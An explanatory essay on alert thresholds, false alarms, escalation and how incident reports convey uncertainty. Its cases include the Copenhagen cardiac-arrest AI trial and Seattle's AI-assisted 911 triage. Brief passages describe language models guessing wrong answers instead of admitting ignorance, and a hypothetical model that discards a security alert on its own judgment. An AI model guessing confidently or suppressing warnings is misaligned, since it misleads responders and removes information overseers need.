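In the invented checkout incident, nobody knew at 14:20 why the European data had stopped. Suppose that an engineer is writing a rule for when monitoring software should page a colleague about such a gap. Let *p* be the probability that European customers really can't pay. A false alarm costs C_false, mostly the colleague's time and sleep. A miss costs C_miss, the sales lost while nobody looks. The expected costs are

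alert: (1 − *p*) × C_false

no alert: *p* × C_miss

Alerting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × C_false is less than *p* × C_miss, which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the software should alert when the probability of a real problem is above 1 / (1 + 100), or just under 1%. At a probability of 5%, the expected harm is 0.95 from alerting and 5 from staying silent, where 1 is the harm of one false alarm. The software should therefore page a colleague, even though 19 out of 20 such pages will be false alarms.

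| Cost of a miss | Alert when the probability exceeds | False alarms per real problem at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 50% | 1 |
| 10 times a false alarm | 9.1% | 10 |
| 100 times a false alarm | 0.99% | 100 |
| 1,000 times a false alarm | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The rule works only if the software's probabilities are accurate and the responder acts on every alert. It also assumes that the hundredth false alarm does no more harm than the first. But each false alarm might make the responder one percentage point more likely to ignore the next real problem. If a miss does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, this effect adds another unit to the harm of a false alarm, and the threshold roughly doubles to 2/102, or about 2%.

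Weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed incident is a matter of judgment. The engineer who gets the page at 3 a.m. and the manager who answers for lost sales will probably disagree about it. A company that never discusses the question still has an alert threshold, perhaps the default setting of its monitoring product.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that don't. A responder who has just received an alert needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are true. That share depends on how common the problem is as well as on the system.

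Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, report all three figures for a model that analysed the audio of emergency calls in Copenhagen. Of 169,049 calls, 1,110 concerned a cardiac arrest that happened before the ambulance arrived. The model had a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%, which give approximately these counts.

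| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 944 | 4,366 | 5,310 |
| No alert | 166 | 163,573 | 163,739 |
| All calls | 1,110 | 167,939 | 169,049 |

Of the 5,310 alerts, 944 were correct, a predictive value of 17.8%. The model gave false alerts for only 2.6% of the calls without an arrest, but there were 151 such calls for every arrest, so false alerts outnumbered true ones by more than four to one. If arrests had been ten times as common, the same model would have had a predictive value of about 70%.

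Dispatchers without the model's help recognized fewer arrests (77.5%) but raised far fewer false alarms, so when they suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time. The model's alerts had only a 17.8% chance of being true, so a dispatcher could reasonably consider it less reliable. Its alerts are still well worth acting on under the rule above if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

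### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg and colleagues tested whether the alerts helped in a randomized trial. From September 2018 to December 2019, the model calculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second during each call. When the probability crossed a threshold, software randomly assigned the call either to show a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen or to record the alert but keep it hidden. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they had instructions to send an ambulance and a physician's vehicle immediately.

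The software assigned 5,242 calls in this way. The researchers removed the false alarms and some other calls, such as repeat calls and those in which someone had already started CPR. This left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

| Result | With alerts (318 calls) | Without alerts (336 calls) | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests the dispatcher recognized | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | 0.15 |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 0.90 |
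| Calls with CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | 0.47 |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0.82 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The lack of any gain in speed is more striking, because the model was faster than the dispatchers. Dispatchers recognized the arrest about 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with about 22 seconds after it would have appeared when the alert was hidden.

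The trial had little room to find an improvement in recognition. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a gain of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognized 90.5% of arrests, so even perfect recognition would have been a gain of only 9.5 points. The rate was this high because the trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, which were probably easier for people to recognize too. By a rough calculation from the counts, the alerts' true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7. The same dispatchers handled both groups of calls, so they may have learned from the visible alerts and done better when the alerts were hidden.

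The researchers also estimated that if dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognized 54 more arrests, the 22 they missed with alerts and the 32 they missed without them. Of the 4,283 false alerts, 2,764 concerned calls that already had the full cardiac-arrest response. Upgrading the other 1,519 would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968.

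That is about 28 extra dispatches for each additional arrest recognized. By the cost rule, obeying every alert is worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as an unneeded urgent dispatch. Many people would accept that trade, though a service short of ambulances might not. Recognizing an arrest also does not guarantee that the patient survives.

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers hadn't complied with the alerts and that more training might have helped. Training might also have taught dispatchers that one alert in six is real and how serious it is to miss a cardiac arrest. A dispatcher who knows both has a reason to act on an alert that is probably false. The alert was only a warning on a screen, so the trial can't show whether a written report with reasons would have persuaded more dispatchers.

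### What false alarms do to responders

In laboratory experiments, people respond to alarms less as false ones become more common. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton interrupted students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true.

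Answering only the same share of alarms as are usually true works badly when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 of 100 alarms are true and someone answers 25 at random, they will catch about six real problems and miss 19. They should answer all 100 if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and none if a false alarm is worse.

False alerts don't always make working professionals less responsive to true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues studied US air traffic controllers in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009). Nearly half of the collision alerts were false, yet controllers at centers with more false alerts were no slower or less likely to respond to true ones. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar and often act before the alert sounds. Copenhagen's dispatchers also had their own evidence because they could hear the caller, and they recognized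 most of the cardiac arrests despite the false alerts. False alerts probably do more harm when a manager is paged about a system they can't see.

Security analysts often have too many alerts to examine each one. In a survey of 2,000 analysts for its *2023 State of Threat Detection*, the security company Vectra AI found that teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. The analysts considered 83% of alerts false. Vectra sells products meant to reduce such alerts, and the figures are estimates rather than counts from logs. But if they are roughly right, a real attack could go unexamined because nobody reached its alert.

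Many of these "false" alarms are accurate detections of harmless behavior. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic call them "benign triggers" in *99% False Positives* (2022), a study based on a survey and interviews with security staff. An administrator logging in at midnight to install an update can set off the same alert as a thief using the administrator's password. The analyst needs to know that the update was scheduled, which a more sensitive detector would not show. A language model with access to the maintenance calendar could add that information to the alert. If the model instead discarded the alert because an update was due, the analyst would not be warned about a thief who logged in that night.

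### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter, and in the last minutes some of them reported that it was descending toward the ship. The ship's Aegis combat system had the correct altitude. Its recordings, which the Navy later examined, show the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code.

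*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the Navy's Aegis system as an example of harm from a bias against automation. It contrasts Aegis with the Army's Patriot, whose operators followed a wrong classification and shot down friendly aircraft, and attributes the difference to the organizations' training, doctrine and procedures. An organization that responds to an accident like Patriot's by telling staff to trust the machine less may therefore make an accident like the Aegis one more likely.

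The Vincennes is a less clear case of a crew knowingly rejecting what the system showed. Altitude appeared as a number on small screens, so an operator had to compare several readings to see that the plane was climbing. The ship was also exchanging fire with Iranian boats. Navy investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read the data. Some later analysts also blame the system, because it had reassigned the airliner's original track number to a distant aircraft that was descending.

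The captain relied on the crew's spoken status reports, which were wrong although the data behind them was right. A drafting tool connected directly to the altitude data might have written "climbing," but it would have helped only if the captain had believed it over several people in the same room.

### Who gets the call, and after how long

An escalation rule specifies whom to contact, how long to wait for an answer, and whom to try next. The severity level usually determines all three.

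| Severity | First call (invented example) | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| SEV1 | On-call engineer and incident commander | Backup engineer after 5 minutes, head of engineering after 10 |
| SEV2 | On-call engineer | Backup engineer after 15 minutes |
| SEV3 | Nobody, but the software opens a ticket | Someone reads the ticket on the next working day |

Under these rules, if the checkout incident were labeled SEV3, no one would investigate the missing European data until the next day. Requiring a call when data is missing can reduce this risk. For example, software could page the on-call engineer whenever a region that normally reports every minute has sent no data for ten minutes, whatever the incident's label.

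Waiting for one person to answer before calling the next is also a compromise. If each of three people independently misses one call in ten, all three will miss the same incident only once in 1,000 times, but the third person hears about a SEV1 incident ten minutes late. The calculation also fails if the phone network is down, because all three will then miss the call. Many systems stop calling people once somebody presses a button to acknowledge the alert. An engineer who presses it half asleep and dozes off again stops the escalation without starting work, so a careful rule also sets a deadline for the first update.

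The cost rule can help a company decide how far to escalate. Suppose again that a missed outage costs 100 and waking one engineer costs 1. An emergency call with ten teams might cost 20, which makes its threshold 20 / (20 + 100), or about 17%. If the chance that European customers can't pay is 5%, the company should wake one engineer but not call the ten teams. If the engineer then finds failed payments from Paris and Berlin, the probability rises well above 17% and the emergency call becomes worthwhile.

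Escalating too often annoys people, takes specialists away from other faults, and leads senior staff to assume that urgent calls can wait. Escalating too little can leave a problem with someone who lacks the authority to stop it. In 2013, security staff in India saw alerts about malware on the network of the US retailer Target and notified the company's security team in Minneapolis. According to *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (Riley, Elgin and colleagues, 2014), the team did not respond, and thieves took the card data. The alert was correct and the staff in India escalated it, but escalation adds little when nobody is required to respond.

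The driver in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had ignored several alerts to keep their hands on the wheel, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It was unclear whether this worked, and the US road safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later.

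### Seattle's 911 prompts

Seattle's fire department uses AI alerts to reduce the response to some calls. The software comes from Corti, the Danish company whose model the Copenhagen researchers tested. One of those researchers, Michael Sayre, is also the department's medical director.

Corti's software monitors every medical 911 call in Seattle. Since December 2023, it has shown dispatchers a message when it identifies a caller who might not need an ambulance right away, according to Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*. The message suggests transferring the caller to a nurse line in Texas run by the city's ambulance contractor. The nurses can give advice, arrange a video appointment, send the caller to a clinic by car or order an ambulance. Dispatchers may ignore the message without penalty.

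For prompts that suggest the nurse line, a false alarm is worse than a miss. A false alarm diverts someone who needed an ambulance, while a miss sends an ambulance to someone who could have managed without one. If the false alarm is 100 times as bad, the software should suggest the nurse line only when the probability that the problem is minor exceeds 100/101, or about 99%. A 1% threshold, which would be reasonable for cardiac arrest alerts, would be reckless for these prompts.

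Seattle's prompts, unlike the alerts in Copenhagen, may have changed what dispatchers do. In a 2024 Corti news release, Sayre credited the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. A department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32% in May 2026. But Seattle did not randomly hide some of the prompts, so other changes could explain part of the increase. Sayre had also hoped that dispatchers would use the nurse line more consistently with one another, but they did not.

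Even if the prompts caused the whole increase, the increase doesn't show that they were right. The department told Beekman that it had no public metrics on whether AI was improving outcomes for callers. It also had not told callers that software was listening. Sayre nevertheless said at a 2025 symposium that "we have now validated that this AI system can work" and proposed using it for more serious calls next.

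The city technology officer who warned the department about bias in 2019 also recommended safeguards, including a plan to share details with the public. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that the safeguards "apparently went almost nowhere." A good overall accuracy rate would not rule out the bias the officer warned about, because the software could still misunderstand callers with certain accents and wrongly divert many of them.

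The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, defended the program before a city council committee in September 2026. According to Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*, Scoggins stressed that dispatchers still make the decision and described the nurse line as a way to cope with a limited number of ambulances. The shortage matters because an ambulance at a minor call can't go to a cardiac arrest. Officials told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI program but did not immediately give details.

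In its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Program*, the City of Seattle promises to check that AI systems comply with the law before use, keep evaluating their accuracy and publish documentation. The city has done some of this for a newer Corti product, which transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients and picks out medical details for the record. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* for that pilot says that crews will tell patients about the transcription and turn it off if they object, but 911 callers have not been given that notice or choice.

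Evaluators need to know what happened to the people whom dispatchers diverted before they can judge the 911 prompts. In 2022, before the prompts existed, 71-year-old Pamela Hogan was transferred to the nurse line, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, and died without receiving care, according to a lawsuit that the ambulance contractor settled in 2026. The city cannot say how unusual that wait was because it does not track how long ambulances take when nurses order them. Its contract also exempts those ambulances from the normal time limits.

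## How a report should state what is uncertain

Seattle's officials at least know they have no figures for those waits. In the invented checkout incident, a manager who reads "service is recovering" can't tell that the European data is missing, because the draft never mentions it. A status report can prevent this by stating what nobody knows yet. Separating these gaps into four kinds helps, because each kind needs a different check.

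| What a responder may not know | At 14:20 in the checkout incident | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a statement is true | Has the rollback finished? | Looking up which version each server runs |
| How large something is | Are 3% of checkouts failing, or 6%? | Counting more checkouts |
| What caused it | Was it the deployment or the database? | Comparing the errors with the database's own measurements |
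| Whether data is missing | Can customers in Europe pay? | Making a test payment from Europe |

A manager can't tell from a general warning such as "figures may change" which check to order. Even a careful range can mislead if it allows for chance but not for missing data. Suppose the 3% comes from six failures in 200 checkouts. Allowing for chance, the true rate in the regions that send data is probably between 1% and 6%. But if Europe, which is sending no data, normally accounts for a third of all checkouts and every payment there is failing, the overall rate is about 35%.

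*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which concerns things that somebody could in theory find out, from uncertainty about the future. All four gaps are epistemic. "The rollback will probably finish by 14:30" is a forecast, and a probability may be the best anyone can offer. But an engineer could check "The rollback has probably finished" in a minute, so the report should also name the person who is checking.

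### Calibration and the Brier score

If a report gives a probability, its reader needs to know how far to trust it. A drafting tool is calibrated if its statements prove correct as often as its stated confidence implies. If a tool marks ten statements as 80% certain, about eight should prove correct. If only six do, the tool looks overconfident by 20 percentage points, but ten statements are too few to be sure, because a perfectly calibrated tool would get six or fewer right about 12% of the time. If 60 out of 100 were correct, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

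Researchers often summarize these gaps as the expected calibration error. They sort *N* statements into groups by stated confidence and compute

*ECE* = sum over all groups of (*n* / *N*) × |average confidence − share correct|

where *n* is the number of statements in a group. For the ten statements above, the error is |0.80 − 0.60| = 0.20. Now suppose the tool also marked ten statements as 60% certain, and eight of those were correct. Its average confidence is 70% and 14 of the 20 statements are right, so it seems perfect overall. The expected calibration error is still 0.20, because both groups are off by that much.

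The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² across all statements, where *p* is the stated probability that a statement is true and *o* is 1 if it proves true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The table compares four ways of labeling the same ten statements, six of which are correct.

| Stated probability | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten | (6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 10 | 0.28 |
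| 50% for all ten | (6 × 0.5² + 4 × 0.5²) / 10 | 0.25 |
| 60% for all ten | (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 | 0.24 |
| 90% for the six correct ones, 10% for the others | (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.1²) / 10 | 0.01 |

The overconfident tool does worse than one that assigns 50% to every statement. The tool that marks all ten at 60% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a manager choose which statement to check first. Only the last tool separates the true statements from the false ones, an ability researchers call discrimination.

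Current models are worse at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones than their calibration suggests, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026). In one of its examples, a model has well-calibrated confidence and gets 25% of its answers wrong. Withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate to 5% also discards more than half of the correct ones. A status report filtered this way would contain few errors but omit much correct information. Marking doubtful statements would usually be better than deleting them, since a responder can still check a marked statement.

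### How people read "likely"

Most reports express doubt in words. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes many studies in which each person used such words consistently but people disagreed about what they meant. One reader might take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%. Institutions also define the words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists the scales of three international bodies, shown here with the one that US intelligence analysts use.

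| Scale | "Likely" | "Very likely" |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence community | 55–80% | 80–95% |
| NATO | 60–90% | More than 90% ("highly likely") |
| European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% | 90–95% |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 66–100% | 90–100% |

An event with an 85% chance is "very likely" to a US analyst but only "likely" to a NATO one. The US scale, in Intelligence Community Directive 203, also includes "almost no chance" (1–5%), "very unlikely" (5–20%), "unlikely" (20–45%), "roughly even chance" (45–55%) and "almost certainly" (95–99%).

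Readers may not use a scale even if it is published. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public eight statements from US intelligence reports, including one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each statement, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the authors meant. The researchers scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the participant's range and the official one by the total span of the two. Someone who read "very unlikely" as 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, would score 10/19, or 53%.

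The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% when the official range appeared in brackets after the phrase. Putting the ranges in a linked table or a mouse-over box made much less difference. In an earlier study that Wintle and colleagues cite, people opened such a table only one time in eight. People may look up definitions of "suspected" or "SEV2" on a company's internal pages just as rarely during an outage.

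The experiment tested understanding rather than decisions. The people who saw the brackets had the answer in front of them, so it is perhaps surprising that their overlap was only 66%. Still, the benefit of numbers seems robust. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* cites an experiment with 1,202 people and the NATO scale, in which numerical ranges did better than words alone, with or without the words beside them.

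Training is a less certain remedy. Wintle and colleagues note that weather forecasters learn to associate set numbers with set phrases, yet still interpret those phrases differently when the context changes. People also read the same word differently depending on how serious the consequences are. A manager might therefore take "likely" to mean one probability when it describes a slow web page and another when it describes lost orders.

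Numbers also let a reader weigh a small chance against a large harm. Under the cost rule for alerts, a 5% chance of a European outage can be reason enough to wake a colleague. But on the US scale, 5% is on the border between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely," and few managers would wake anyone for an outage described that way.

The usual objection to numbers is that they can make a guess look rigorous. The engineer who asked "maybe the 13:50 deploy?" had no basis for choosing 60% over 40%, so a drafting tool that supplied a figure would be inventing it. The report could instead give the evidence for the guess, which is that the errors appeared soon after the deployment. Ranges are more useful for things somebody has counted, such as failed payments.

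A model that rewrites these words can distort them further. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models what probability they would assign to 11 expressions and compared the answers with a summary of 20 studies of people. The models tended to read the expressions as more probable than people did, and they varied most on "possible." If a colleague writes that a database failure is "possible," the model may therefore report a higher risk than the colleague meant, especially if it replaces the word with a percentage.

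### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Writers may leave out doubts because they fear losing readers' trust. Van der Bles and colleagues ran four online experiments with a total of 4,249 people, and a trial on the BBC News website, to test whether this fear is justified. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000, or a statement that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower."

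| What people read | Average trust in the number | Average trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with the verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Higher scores mean more trust. The range made no significant difference to either score, but the caveat lowered both. A second experiment used only the unemployment figure. The caveat again reduced trust in the number but did not affect trust in the writers.

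Readers should put less weight on a shaky figure, but the phrase "somewhat higher or lower" makes them doubt a figure without telling them how wrong it could be. A manager who reads it may ignore an estimate that was good enough to act on.

The width of a range may not affect how uncertain readers think an estimate is. In the second experiment, some people saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, but both groups thought the estimate was about equally uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people couldn't judge whether a range was wide or narrow without context. An incident report can supply that context by connecting the range to a decision, for example: "Between 1% and 6% of payments are failing. Even 1% is enough to keep the sale closed."

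Other studies of ranges have had mixed results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites one in which people expressed less trust in scientists after reading a range for future COVID-19 deaths than after reading a single number. A forecast about a frightening subject may be closer to what people read in a disaster than unemployment figures are. But people in both studies were judging information in general rather than deciding what to do in the next ten minutes.

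### What readers infer from a model's wording

A model's text may leave out useful information about the model's reliability. Researchers can estimate the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared this internal confidence with readers' confidence in the same answers.

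In the first set of experiments, 122 people saw multiple-choice or trivia questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The table shows how well the two kinds of confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones. Each figure is the probability that, in a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one was given higher confidence, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

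| Model that answered | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers could barely tell good answers from bad ones, although the models' internal figures separated the two fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, the readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

Another 179 people then saw explanations in three lengths that began with "I am sure," "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure." Readers had less confidence in answers that began with "I am not sure." They also had more confidence in longer explanations, even though the extra text did not help them spot wrong answers. Readers could likewise trust a long, well-organized status report more than they should.

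Steyvers and colleagues next simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only participants' responses to explanations with the appropriate phrase. Participants' calibration and discrimination both improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They mostly lacked relevant expertise, and when they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

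Unlike the participants, a manager in an outage can send someone to look. "Not sure whether the database is involved" is useful if a database engineer can check before the decision, and much less useful if nobody can. The participants were also members of the public judging quiz answers from models that are now old, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to incident staff or current drafting tools.

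A tool can also estimate confidence from a model's text alone. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method in which software compares each statement with several other answers the model generated to the same question. The software then adds a phrase that people usually understand to mean that level of confidence, using published averages for 35 expressions. If nine of ten drafts gave the deployment as the cause, the finished report might describe this as "very likely."

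But all ten drafts would come from the same six channel entries and the same model, which tends to attribute incidents to deployments. Their agreement would show that the model is consistent, but they could all be wrong. A status report that says "very likely" should therefore include the evidence, so that the manager can see that it consists of a question and a coincidence of timing.

### Models that guess

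A report's wording can convey a model's uncertainty only if the model doesn't guess instead. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* measures guessing with 6,000 factual recall questions in six domains. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly to which it gave a wrong answer rather than an "I don't know" response.

| Model | Wrong answers when it did not know |
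|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The rates for the two GPT models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). These models are all among the strongest available, so guessing is not limited to weak ones.

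A model can give fewer wrong answers without knowing more, because it declines more questions. Out of 100 questions, Argon answers about 48 correctly and 2 wrongly, and declines the other 50. Carbon answers 58 correctly and about 5 wrongly, and declines 37. A team that can easily look things up might prefer Argon, while one that can't might prefer Carbon, which gives ten more correct answers but three more wrong ones.

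In the test, models must recall facts from memory, whereas an incident drafting tool works mainly from alerts and messages. A model that guesses at obscure facts may still avoid guessing when it has a chat log to work from. The models that Tran and colleagues tested rarely cited a lack of evidence, which is reason for concern, but those were older models. A company could run its own test on closed incidents by giving the model only the first 20 minutes of each channel and counting how often the draft names a cause that nobody had yet established.

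The test should be repeated whenever the model changes. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a separate test of questions about software code, even though its overall score on Artificial Analysis's main index went up. Artificial Analysis attributes the lower score to GPT-6.2 Sol being more likely to omit key facts.

### Rating the certainty of crisis posts

After an earthquake, a model may have thousands of unverified posts to summarize. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) proposes rating each post before the model writes anything. The system sorts posts from the social network X by subject, such as casualties or damaged buildings. It then gives a model each post along with the US Geological Survey's estimate of the earthquake's local impact.

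The model gives each post a plausibility score from 1 to 5, based on how well the post fits the official estimate, and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for that rating. It rates every post three times, and the software averages the results. The system divides the posts into four groups, and the model writes a separate report on each. The researchers suggest using the reports in the first hours.

| Post | Model confident in its rating | Model not confident in its rating |
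|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Use in the first internal briefings | Monitor, or send someone to verify |
| Implausible | Treat as a possible rumor or an unusual local event | Leave until later |

Keeping the implausible posts is a strength of the design. In March 2025, an earthquake in Myanmar caused a high-rise to collapse in Bangkok, far from the epicenter, while the rest of the city had little structural damage. A true post about the collapse would have conflicted with any regional estimate, so a filter that deleted implausible posts would have removed one of the most important facts of the day.

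The study provides little evidence that the ratings are right. Douglas and colleagues measured how varied the ratings were, but they did not check whether posts rated plausible were true more often than posts rated implausible, and they did not show the reports to emergency managers. Their measure, entropy, is 0 bits if every post gets the same rating and 2.32 bits if all five ratings are equally common. The scores for the six earthquakes ranged from 0.89 to 1.82 bits. Random ratings would score close to the maximum, so variety alone doesn't show that the ratings are meaningful.

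The confidence scores also clustered heavily at 100, which suggests that the model, a small one from 2024, was overconfident. The abstract mentions more than 200,000 posts, but the results list only about 28,700.

The word "confidence" is also ambiguous. Douglas and colleagues define it as the model's certainty about its own rating, but in discussing their results, they suggest that many implausible posts had high confidence because people state false claims with great certainty. That refers to the certainty of the person who wrote the post. If the researchers can confuse the two meanings, a tired responder who reads "low plausibility, high confidence" could too. "This post doesn't fit the official estimate, and nobody has checked it" would be harder to misunderstand.

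### What to put in the report

Experiments support some of the elements that a report could use to show uncertainty. Others come from custom or plain reasoning.

| Element | What it tells the reader | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | How far off a figure could be | Experiments with the public on understanding and trust |
| Wording that matches the evidence | How much to rely on a statement | Experiments with the public on quiz answers |
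| Confirmed, suspected and unknown | What to act on and what to check | Custom, and Douglas and colleagues' related design, which they did not test on readers |
| As-of time | Whether the report is still current | Custom in situation reports |
| Source of each claim | Whom to ask, and how good the evidence is | Custom in situation reports |
| What would change the assessment | Which new facts to watch for | Reasoning |
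| Time of the next update | When silence means that something is wrong | Custom in incident communication |

Machine-written situation reports often lack the source and time of each claim. The source is harder to supply than the time, because someone has to keep track of it through every summary.

With these elements, the checkout draft might read as follows.

> This is the checkout status as of 14:20, from the on-call engineer. About 3% of the checkouts we can see are failing, and no data is arriving from Europe. We have confirmed that the error rate was 8% at 14:02 and 3% at 14:18, and that a rollback of the 13:50 deployment started at 14:09. We have not confirmed the cause. An engineer asked at 14:05 whether it was the deployment, but a database lag that began at 13:40 could also explain the errors. We don't know whether the rollback has finished or whether customers in Europe can pay.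 Failed payments in Europe would raise the severity, and errors that continue after the rollback finishes would point to the database. The next update will be at 14:35, or earlier if European data returns.

The new version gives no probability for either cause, because nobody in the channel has a basis for one. It also gives no range for the 3%, because the channel doesn't record how many checkouts the figure comes from. If it did, the range would belong next to the percentage.

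This report is about eight times as long as the original draft, and a manager reading it on a phone may stop after the first paragraph. That paragraph therefore has to mention Europe, even though most of the detail comes later. For a minor fault, the first paragraph and the time of the next update might be enough.

"Confirmed" is the riskiest label, because readers take it to mean they can stop checking. A sensible rule would let a drafting tool use it only for a measurement or an action in the record, and never for a cause. If a report promises an update at 14:35, someone has to stop and write it, but the manager knows to call if it doesn't arrive.

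### Correcting a wrong report

Some reports will still be wrong, and their readers need to be told quickly. On January 13, 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent an alert to phones and television stations across the state, warning of an incoming ballistic missile and adding, "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." There was no missile. The agency was running an exercise, and the worker who sent the alert thought the threat was real. The timeline below combines accounts from MPR News (2018) and the US Federal Communications Commission's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

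| Time | Event | Minutes after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 | The agency sends the alert | 0 |
| 8:09 | It tells the governor that the alert was false | 2 |
| 8:20 | It posts a correction on Twitter and Facebook | 13 |
| 8:24 | The governor shares the correction | 17 |
| 8:45 | It sends a correction through the alert system | 38 |

The agency took at most two minutes to discover the mistake. For the other 36, it knew the alert was false but had not sent a correction through the alert system. The governor attributed part of his own delay to not knowing his Twitter password. *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, a summary by NPSTC, a US public safety communications group, says many people who tried to check by phone couldn't get through because 911 lines were congested. The FCC concluded that reasonable safeguards and protocols would have prevented both the false alert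 and the delay in correcting it.

A correction should therefore go out through every channel that carried the mistake. If the checkout draft reached managers by email and customers through the status page, a new message in the engineers' chat channel would miss most of the people it misled. Sending a newer report isn't enough either, because readers may not notice that one sentence has changed. The correction should identify the wrong statement, replace it and tell people what to do differently:

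> This 15:10 update corrects the 14:20 checkout report, in which we wrote that the deployment caused the errors. We have not established the cause. If you stopped work on the database because of that report, please resume it.

If a tool drafts the reports, someone also has to correct the stored summary that the model will use for the 15:30 update, or the old cause may reappear. A company can prepare for most of this before an incident by listing who receives each kind of report, giving more than one person the passwords for the public accounts, and writing a correction template with blanks for the wrong statement and its replacement.

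## How people check a draft before acting on it

Hawaii's emergency agency took 38 minutes to withdraw its false missile alert through the alert system. A second person reading the message before it went out might have stopped it in seconds. But Hou and colleagues note that emergency medical staff often disregard tools they find slow or cumbersome. People are likely to skip a check that takes more time than they have to decide.

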